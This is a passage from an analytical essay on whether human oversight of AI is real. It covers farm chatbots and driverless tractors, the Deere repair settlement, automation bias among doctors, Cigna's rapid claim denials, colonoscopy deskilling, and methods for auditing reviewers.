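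*Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an even smaller system with five people at two sites in Punjab, Pakistan. One of the five left midway. Soil sensors sent readings to a language model, which gave advice over WhatsApp in the user's own language. The participants had barely looked at a dashboard showing the same readings, but they used the chatbot nearly every day. One farm manager put off irrigating after the chatbot reported that the soil was moist enough.

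At the other site, the chatbot warned a worker that his spinach was growing in very acidic soil and suggested lime or neem oil to correct it. He told the researchers that the advice was "solid and correct", but he couldn't afford the treatment, so he did nothing. The neem oil suggestion was wrong, because neem oil is a pesticide and won't make soil less acidic. The pH reading of between 4.3 and 4.7 might also have come from a faulty sensor, since soils in Punjab are mostly alkaline.

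The worker had complete authority over his plot, but he could not afford to follow good advice. He also did not know enough to tell when advice was wrong, and the chatbot's clear language probably made his lack of knowledge harder to notice. An adviser who visited the field could have tested the soil.

### What farmers say they want from AI

Surveys suggest that many farmers would rather get their advice from a person. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, asked 250 German farmers about advice on spraying wheat against fungus. Each farmer saw three pairs of advisers, with one human and one AI in each pair, and was told whether each adviser's advice had improved the farm's results 85, 90 or 95 per cent of the time. The farmers used a slider to show how much more they would pay for one adviser than for the other.

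*Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* reports that most farmers would value the AI as highly as a human adviser only if it performed 11 to 30 per cent better. If both performed equally well, the AI would have to cost 21 to 56 per cent less.

The direction of the result is much more trustworthy than its size. If a human is right 90 per cent of the time, an AI that did 11 per cent better would be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and one that did 30 per cent better couldn't exist. The widest gap any farmer saw in the survey was 95 against 85 per cent, a difference of about 12 per cent, so the upper end of the range must come from extending the trend beyond the choices farmers were given.

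The University of Vermont describes a choice experiment by Maaz Gardezi of Virginia Tech and colleagues, in which more than 2,000 professional crop advisers in North America compared AI tools that differed in price, accuracy, data requirements and data ownership. The advisers preferred easy-to-use tools to extremely accurate ones that needed a lot of farm data. They also wanted to edit the recommendations, check them in the field and keep at least shared control of the data.

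Both studies measured what people said they would choose. None of the German farmers paid for the advice or lost a crop by following it, and advisers have an obvious interest in saying that AI should support them. Someone who distrusts AI in a questionnaire may use it daily once it is available on WhatsApp, as the participants in Pakistan did. People may also ask for editable recommendations but never edit them.

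Farm records would be better evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that farms log planned and actual fertiliser doses. This would show how often growers depart from the software's advice, and comparing the log with the harvest would help show whether they were right to do so.

### Sprayers, milking robots and driverless tractors

A farmer can refuse an AI system's advice before anything happens, whereas a machine in the field or barn acts within limits the farmer has set. The table describes typical arrangements, though products differ.

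| Machine | What the farmer sets | What the machine decides | When it calls for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-guided sprayer | Field, herbicide, dose, sensitivity to weeds | Which nozzles to open, and when | A dirty camera or a blocked nozzle |
| Milking robot | How often each cow may be milked, her feed, alarm limits | Whether to milk the cow at the gate, how to attach the cups, whether to divert the milk | A breakdown, a failed milking, an overdue cow, signs of infection |
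| Driverless tractor | Field map, task, speed, seed rate and depth | Steering, turning, stopping | An obstacle, a lost signal, a fault |

A camera-guided sprayer usually has a driver, who can see when something goes badly wrong and switch to spraying the whole field. Smaller mistakes show up later as surviving weeds.

A milking robot works without anyone present. Cows walk up to it when they like, and it reads each cow's tag and decides whether to milk her based on how long ago she was last milked. One robot typically serves about 60 cows, each milked two and a half to three times a day, for a total of 150 to 180 milkings. The farmer gets a list of cows that need attention.

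Milking robots change how farmers notice illness. A farmer who milks by hand or in a parlour sees every cow twice a day, including those that seem healthy. With a robot, the farmer may look mainly at the cows the system flags, so the alarm limits partly determine which animals a person examines. A farmer who still walks through the herd every day can notice signs of illness that the sensors miss.

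Driverless tractors take over a longer job. In April, *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) reported that Quint Pottinger, a Kentucky corn and soybean farmer, planned to plant 90 per cent of his 2026 crop with one. By September he had planted all 2,000 acres that way, according to *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026). On a typical day he woke the tractor's computer with a text message at about 5.30 a.m., checked the cameras and started the tractor by six. It then planted until around midnight.

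Three years of drought pushed Pottinger to switch to driverless equipment. He had already cut fertiliser, employees and equipment when a conversation with his lender left him to choose between cutting costs further and giving up. Strip-Till Farmer reports that a smaller tractor, a planter and the driverless kit from Sabanto cost about $200,000, compared with about $750,000 for his old equipment. The new planter is half as wide as the old one but works far longer hours. Pottinger told Precision Farming Dealer (2026) that it covered close to 100 acres a day, up from 60 or 70, and that he had once watched it plant while he was in a meeting.

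Pottinger still decided what to plant, where and how deep. When the tractor planted seed at the wrong depth at 3.5 miles an hour, he changed the gear. But when the tractor works long hours, a bad setting can affect more of the crop before anyone notices. Corn takes a week or more to come up, and at 100 acres a day the tractor can plant 700 acres in that time, over a third of his crop. He can't wait to see a mistake in the plants, as he could with a sprayer, so someone has to dig up seeds behind the planter and check.

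A driver still sits in the combine at harvest, and almost none of the several hundred thousand American farms that grow corn or soybeans plant a whole crop autonomously. Morgan calls Pottinger the first in the United States to do so. No-Till Farmer, citing the Kentucky Department of Agriculture, calls him the first in Kentucky and says he joined fewer than 50 farms nationwide.

Other kinds of automation have spread further. John Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, said that farmers used its camera-guided sprayers on more than 5 million acres in 2025. For comparison, Americans plant about 180 million acres of corn and soybeans a year. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that 27 per cent of US farms used precision agriculture, a much broader category that includes tractors with automatic steering. Robots milk a large share of the dairy cows in Scandinavia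 and the Netherlands.

Manufacturers don't expect driverless farms soon. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) summarises a report by Hexagon, which sells positioning technology for such tractors. According to the report, hybrids are more likely for now, with a farmer driving to the field and then letting the machine work alone. Although Hexagon would profit from quicker adoption, its report lists price, patchy mobile coverage and a lack of skilled people as obstacles.

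Simple farm jobs are the first to be automated. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes a kit from the American manufacturer Agco that plans and carries out tillage, the breaking up of soil, from a map with little human input. Tillage is easier to hand over than planting because a missed strip can wait until the next day.

### Whether farm work changes or disappears

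Researchers at the University of California, Davis, followed 16 orchard operations for three years and conducted 165 interviews. They found that automation changed people's work but did not eliminate it. Following the same operations for three years gives better evidence than a survey taken in the week a machine arrives. But three years is short compared with the life of an orchard or a tractor, and the machines studied still needed a lot of attention.

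Suppose an orchard needs 1,200 hours of mowing and spraying a year. If one person has to watch each driverless machine, the job still takes 1,200 hours of labor, and a driver interviewed about it would describe a change from driving to supervising. If one person can watch four machines, the job takes 300 hours, plus perhaps 100 for repairs and refilling, so the orchard would need two-thirds less labor.

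A maker of driverless kits told AgriTechTomorrow that one operator can run several machines, "significantly reducing payroll". This is a sales claim, and it depends on the machines rarely stopping. Four tractors that each need help once an hour would keep a supervisor busy, especially if the tractors are a mile apart.

Radiologists kept their jobs partly because faster scans led doctors to order more of them. But an orchard has a fixed number of trees, and in the example it would need three times as many to keep the same people busy. A grower might buy a neighbour's land, but then the neighbour's workers may lose their jobs. Demand for almonds also doesn't triple when spraying becomes cheaper.

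The decline may be slower because many farms can't find enough workers, so a machine may fill a vacancy. In John Deere's own magazine, a farmer says a driverless tractor let her work an extra 1,000 acres that she would otherwise have needed help to cover. Picking soft fruit is also much harder to automate than driving between rows of trees, so orchard pickers may keep their jobs long after drivers lose theirs.

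Job losses on farms are also easy to miss. Pottinger had let employees go before he bought the driverless tractor, so it didn't directly replace them, but now he may never need to hire them back. Layoff counts leave out seasonal workers who aren't called back the following spring. The orchard finding will probably stop holding, at least for driving jobs, once one person can supervise several machines at a time. It may hold much longer for repair work and the harvest.

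### What the manufacturer controls

A farmer who makes all the seasonal and field decisions can still lose control over repairs to the company that made the machine. On a modern tractor, an electronic fault can stop the engine, and a replacement part may not work until software has paired it with the rest of the machine. If only a dealer has that software, the farmer can't go back to work until the dealer is available, and during harvest that delay may matter more than any of the machine's settings.

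Manufacturers also gain influence through subscriptions and software updates. Deere offers driverless soil preparation as a pay-per-use service. This spares farmers a large purchase, but a farm that has sold its second tractor and let its driver go has little choice if the price rises. An update could also change how a sprayer recognises weeds. The same sensitivity setting would then produce different results, and the manufacturer would be making part of the rule-level decision.

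Data can tie a farm to one company as well. Years of yield maps and spraying records make advice more accurate, and a farmer who can't take them to a competitor has to build up new records after changing machines. The North American crop advisers seem to have understood this when they ranked tools that offered shared or full control of the data far above those that gave control to the company.

The main legal dispute so far concerns repairs. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, and a group of states sued Deere. They alleged that Deere makes the only software that can do every electronic repair on its equipment, and that supplying it only to authorised dealers raised costs and caused delays. Deere settled with the FTC and five states on July 8, 2026, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, and will pay $1 million towards the states'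 legal costs, according to Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026).

The settlement requires Deere to offer farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers, on fair terms, for ten years. The FTC says these resources cover reading and clearing fault codes, pairing new electronic parts, and restarting a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Farmers can therefore decide for themselves to restart a machine that its software has shut down, where before they had to wait for a dealer. Deere and its dealers also may not retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs, and 404 Media reports that farmers can still sue Deere themselves. A Deere vice-president called the settlement "good news for our customers" (Corridor Business Journal, *John Deere settles with FTC, states over right to repair suit*).

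The order has limits. Deere has to share a new repair tool only once more than half of its American dealers have it, so it could keep a tool exclusive to 40 per cent of them. The listed resources cover diagnosis and repair, but they don't let a farmer inspect or change the model that distinguishes weeds from crops, and they don't settle who owns the field data. The order will have the force of law only once a judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July.

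Deere has proposed paying $99 million to settle a separate class action brought by farmers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Deadline approaching for eligible farmers to opt out* that a right-to-repair advocate urged farmers to opt out because the payments are small and anyone who accepts gives up the right to sue over similar repair problems. The opt-out deadline was December 4.

Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, asked the court to suspend the deadlines in John Deere's $99 million right-to-repair settlement. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) reports his allegation that records from his farm and 12 others had missing invoices, duplicates, and repairs billed to people who had already sold the machine. The money comes from a fixed fund, so a farmer with missing invoices could receive too little. DTN Progressive Farmer reported on December 7 that the judge had rejected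 Wilson's emergency challenge (*Judge Denies Farm Challenge to $99M John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, 2026). Farmers have until December 31 to file a claim, and the court will consider in January whether the settlement is fair.

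## Why human review can become a formality

A farmer whose sprayer misses weeds will see them in the field a week later. A radiologist who approves a wrong AI result may not find out for two years, and an insurance doctor who signs a wrong denial may never find out. Without prompt feedback, reviewers can gradually stop overruling a machine even though they still have the right to. They may trust the machine too much, see too few errors to stay alert, lack time, have reasons to agree with it, or lose the skill to disagree.

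### Accepting wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI, though the experiment used no real AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

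| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Over all 40 scans, that group was right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the invented AI.

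The radiologists never rated scans without a suggestion, so the drop combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60 per cent of scans correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, not 60. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep software that was wrong on 30 per cent of scans.

Language models give reasons as well as ratings, which might make their mistakes either easier to spot or more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critically evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately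 put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 per cent with flawed ones.

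Only half the cases contained errors, so a 14-point gap overall implies a gap of about 28 points on the flawed cases, provided the errors did not affect the others. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Its error rate was also much higher than a good model's would be.

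Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied mistakes that a model made on its own. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they then saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

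In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Doctors who thought the cited sources did not support the model kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Citations are meant to let readers check an answer, but here they seem to have made some wrong answers more convincing. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so doctors who already found the answer persuasive may have judged its sources more favorably.

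In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* describes, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations. People also defer more when an answer is hard to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

At least one study found little automation bias among very experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. False alarms from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 per cent, though each percentage rests on only 30 readings.

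*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted an AI error in 0.2 per cent of observations. That is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Measured the same way, the dermatologists gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3 per cent. But the dermatologist was right and the model wrong in only 48 of those decisions, and 17 is 35 per cent of 48. A low rate of harm across all decisions may therefore mean that reviewers are careful or that the AI is seldom wrong.

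### Fewer errors, less attention

These experiments made errors common enough to count, but in everyday work a good system leaves reviewers very few to catch. Bainbridge's warning about people who watch displays where little happens applies to these reviewers. Psychologists have also found that people in laboratory search tasks miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Suppose a radiologist reviews 50 AI results a day. If the AI is wrong once in 20 cases, she has two or three errors to catch each day. If it is wrong once in 1,000, she has one to catch about every four working weeks, and she may not find out if she misses it. On all the other days, the results would be the same if she didn't check at all.

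The reviewer's doubts also become less reliable as the AI improves. Suppose she is right 90 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is also right 90 per cent of the time, she is right in half of their disagreements. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, she is right in only one in 12. She will learn, correctly, that she is usually wrong when she objects. But if she stops objecting, even the errors she notices will go through.

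When an AI improves, its reviewer can start to catch a smaller share of its errors, and in an extreme case more errors remain than before. In 10,000 cases, an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time makes 500 errors, and a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of them leaves 150. If the AI improves to 98 per cent, it makes only 200 errors, but a reviewer who now catches 20 per cent of them leaves 160. Her performance has to fall a long way for this to happen. If she still caught 40 per cent, 120 errors would remain and patients would be better off with the new system.

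Clinical evidence for this mechanism is thin. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments. In one, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In the other, AI that marked growths in the bowel reduced doctors' eye movements, which may be a sign of inattention or just of a quicker search.

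*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* looked at 1,700 bowel examinations at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 49.9 per cent of patients during their first three procedures of the day, but in only 39.9 per cent later on. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40 per cent all day. The doctors apparently lost the benefit of the AI because they grew tired of its many alerts, not because it made too few errors to keep them attentive. They still did no worse than colleagues without it.

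A realistic test of an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 cases would be expensive, because researchers would need about 100,000 reviews to observe 100 errors. They usually raise the rate instead. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half the mammograms came from women with cancer, whereas screening with AI in the MASAI trial found cancer in about six women per 1,000. Readers who expect cancer in half the scans probably search harder than they would at work.

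### Three hundred thousand denials

Even an alert reviewer needs time. The clearest record of rushed review concerns insurance claims, where the software applied a fixed list of rules. It was not modern AI and did not diagnose anyone.

More than a decade ago, Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, built a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The software checks each test or treatment on a bill against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

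ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said 50 claims took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials take 100 hours; at three minutes each, they would take 15,000. A full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months, so Cigna used less than a third of one doctor's time for work that would have occupied about 47 doctors. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. At three minutes each, those would have taken 6,050 hours, more than four times the total number of hours in January and February.

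Three minutes is only an illustration, and some mismatched bills may need less. But the system was meant to make review cheap. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed it, told ProPublica that checking a small claim properly could cost more than paying it. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and the company added the test. People at Cigna therefore decided what went on the list, but the doctors who later signed the denials could hardly have changed anything.

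The doctors who signed the denials seldom heard about their mistakes. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. One who did, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had to go to an outside reviewer before Cigna paid for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx did not let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screening and can't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. Oregon Public Broadcasting reported that Cigna also said automation leaves its doctors more time for complex cases, and that a denial should not raise costs for patients who use providers in its network. A ProPublica reporter replied that PxDx does approve matching claims automatically, but that the 300,000 were denials. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions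 about the numbers.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed, but he found that none of the six named plaintiffs had adequately stated a claim for denial of benefits and let them try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports.

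By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. The two sides proposed to finish written arguments by March 2027 on whether the case can be a class action, and an earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Whether these reviews broke the law is still undecided.

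A radiologist who spends five hours a day reviewing 100 AI drafts has three minutes for each, far more than 1.2 seconds. If each draft contains 15 statements, she has 12 seconds to check each one, including the time to search the image.

### When agreeing is safer

Cigna also measured its doctors' speed. Each month they received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. For prior authorisations, in which an insurer approves expensive care in advance, dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes, according to a later ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Some of the company's doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time. Most drug requests were supposed to take two to five minutes.

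A time target discourages disagreement because overriding a recommendation takes longer than accepting it. Suppose a doctor has two hours to review 60 cases, and needs one minute to agree with the software but ten minutes to open the file, disagree and write down her reasons. She can override it at most six times. If nine of the recommendations are wrong, she will have to accept at least three of them, however good her judgement is.

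The employer may also earn more when its reviewers accept denials. ProPublica reported in another investigation that EviCore, a Cigna company that reviews prior authorisations for other insurers, can adjust its AI-backed algorithm to produce more denials. Some of EviCore's contracts pay it more for larger cuts in health spending.

Liability can make agreement safer for the doctor herself. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, she can argue that she relied on an approved tool. If she overrules it and it was right, a patient's lawyer can show the court the correct answer that she rejected. Suppose the second kind of mistake costs her three times as much as the first, and let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong. Agreeing then has an expected cost of *p*, while overriding has an expected cost of 3(1 − *p*). Overriding is cheaper for her only if

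*p* > 3(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.75.

If both mistakes would harm the patient equally, the patient would want her to override the advice whenever *p* is above 0.5. When *p* is between 0.5 and 0.75, she protects herself by following advice she thinks is probably wrong.

The threefold penalty is an invented figure, and courts have decided too few cases about medical AI for doctors to know the real one. Liability may also have the opposite effect if fear of a lawsuit makes radiologists check every result. Radiologists don't always follow instructions to agree with the AI, either. In the MASAI trial, they cleared most of the specially flagged scans.

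Similar pressures exist in journalism. A Cleveland.com journalist was criticized for using AI too little, which gives colleagues a reason to accept AI drafts. A farmer, by contrast, can overrule his sprayer without answering to a manager.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Even reviewers with time and good incentives need to be able to do the work themselves. The most discussed evidence that AI erodes this ability comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after, when doctors used AI on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

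| | Colonoscopies | Patients with at least one adenoma or cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors found adenomas or cancers in 145 of the 648 later patients. At the old rate, they would have found them in about 184.

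A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused this, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The later patients were somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences.

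Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacked withdrawal times, which record how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates were unusually high by chance.

The result for patients examined with AI is ambiguous too. Their detection rate was 3 percentage points lower than the rate before AI was introduced, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the doctors had become worse and the AI only partly made up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower both later rates even if the doctors were just as skilled.

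Data from comparable clinics without AI would have helped to separate these explanations. If detection there had fallen from 28 to 24 per cent over the same winter, AI could account for only about 2 of the 6 points. A trial could go further and randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it.

Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, the explanation Budzyń and colleagues favour. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, though advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

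Later studies have not reproduced the decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors for three years at a Yokohama hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved further, and the others showed no significant change.

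This is the best sign so far that working with AI might improve a specialist's unaided skill, but the doctors could also have improved through practice. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group working entirely without AI. A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancers. It suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so more of the seriously ill patients may have been examined without AI.

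A third study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used a measure from Norway's national registry, the share of examinations that find a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes a prospective trial that found no gain or loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies leave deskilling among experienced specialists possible but unproven.

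The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several randomised experiments. High-school students with unrestricted AI did better than other students on mathematics practice problems, but worse once they lost access to it. An AI tutor designed to guide them without giving away too much largely prevented the harm. Programmers who learnt an unfamiliar software library with AI understood it less well afterwards. None of these people were doctors, but the results support Wu's worry about radiology trainees more than fears about mid-career specialists.

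### Ignoring AI that is right

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. In the dermatology study, the model was right and the doctor wrong in 171 decisions. The doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of these and kept their wrong answer in the other 61, more than three times the 17 errors they made by following bad advice. When they saw no support in the cited sources, they accepted the model's right answer only 34 per cent of the time.

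Some doctors who have access to AI don't use it. In the GPT-5.4 trial, Wu and colleagues found that doctors who used AI wrote considerably better plans than those who did not. The researchers randomly assigned access but not use, so the users may also have been more diligent. Still, neglect of AI advice plausibly helps explain why Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed much better than doctors who could consult it. The chest X-ray experiment measured this neglect directly.

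A general warning to distrust AI could therefore do harm. If such a warning had stopped the dermatologists from following any of the wrong advice, they would have given 17 more correct answers. But if it had also made them reject a sixth of the correct advice they followed, they would have lost 18 correct answers.

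## How to test whether human oversight is real and what improves it

A general warning to distrust the AI can backfire, so a hospital that wants to fix weak review first has to find out how its own reviewers go wrong. It should check whether they have what they need to catch a mistake, and then whether they catch any.

### Six conditions for effective control

Researchers have drawn up several lists of what a reviewer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises one by Sterz and colleagues, in which a reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, split the work into noticing a problem and acting on it. To notice a problem, a reviewer must have the right information, spot the part that matters and interpret it correctly. To act,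 she must be able and willing to intervene, and have a practical way to do so at that moment.

The table turns these ideas into six conditions that an outsider could check.

| Condition | Observable test |
|---|---|
| Independent information | Do access logs show that she opened the scan, notes or accounts before she approved the output? |
| Enough time | How long does a careful colleague need to check a sample of cases fully, and does the schedule allow that long? |
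| Competence | How well does she do each year on cases with known answers and no AI? |
| Authority to stop or change the output | Did her last 20 overrides all take effect before the output reached anyone, without a manager's permission? |
| No penalty for justified disagreement | Do reviewers whose overrides proved right get the same pay and appraisals as colleagues who seldom object? |
| Feedback on outcomes | Of 20 cases she reviewed six months ago, how many results has she heard about? |

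The tests are easy to run, and failing one is enough to show a problem. Cigna's doctors would have failed the first test because, although they had the authority to approve claims, by their own account they signed denials without opening the files. Passing all six is much weaker evidence that oversight is real, since a log can show that a radiologist opened a scan but not that she looked at it properly.

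*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to studies in which people oversee a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect and correct its errors. The six conditions are closer to a checklist, so an institution that relies on review to keep people safe also needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch.

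### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes, is the easiest figure to collect. For example, two reviewers might each check the same 1,000 cases, in which the AI made 20 errors.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught, out of 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Correct outputs overturned, out of 980 | 0 | 16 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
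| Errors left after review | 2 | 34 |

Reviewer A removes nine-tenths of the AI's errors, while Reviewer B leaves more errors than the AI made on its own. A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell them apart, because both accept 98.2 per cent of the AI's outputs. Kottler's check, which compares how often a reviewer accepts the AI's results with how often the AI is right, also gives the same result for both: 98.2 per cent against 98 per cent.

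Following up the overrides would expose reviewer B, who was right in only 2 of 18. But it would miss a reviewer who let 18 errors through if she overrode the AI only twice and was right both times.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, which suggests a better measure. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs from how readily they object. With *c* as the share of errors caught and *s* as the share of correct outputs overturned, the standard measure of the first is

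*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*s*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Reviewer B has a *c* of 10 per cent and an *s* of 1.6 per cent, so her *d*′ is −1.28 + 2.14, or about 0.86. Someone who was guessing would score 0. Reviewer A's *s* of zero has no finite *z*, but counting it as half a case, a common correction, gives her a *d*′ of about 4.6.

A manager who told reviewer B to object more often would not raise her *d*′. If she overturned 10 per cent of correct outputs, the same formula implies that she would catch about a third of the errors, so she would correct about 7 outputs and spoil 98. She needs better information or more training before anyone encourages her to object more often.

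### Inserting known errors

Institutions seldom know *c*, because nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed. They can create one by planting errors themselves. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a protocol for testing AI's judgement in science that can also be used to test human reviewers. Its steps are to establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, introduce one known error, and locate the discrepancy with quoted evidence and a fresh calculation.

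If reviewer A caught 18 of 20 planted errors and reviewer B caught 2, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for their catch rates would be 68 to 99 per cent and 1 to 32 per cent, so 20 errors are plenty to tell these two apart. Telling a reviewer who catches 80 per cent from one who catches 90 per cent would take about 200 planted errors per reviewer. A small programme can therefore identify very poor reviewers, but it shouldn't be used to rank good ones.

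A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, one of them with a planted error, sees 20 planted errors in a working month. At three minutes per case, the test takes her an hour. Preparing the cases takes longer, but a hospital can give the same set to all its reviewers.

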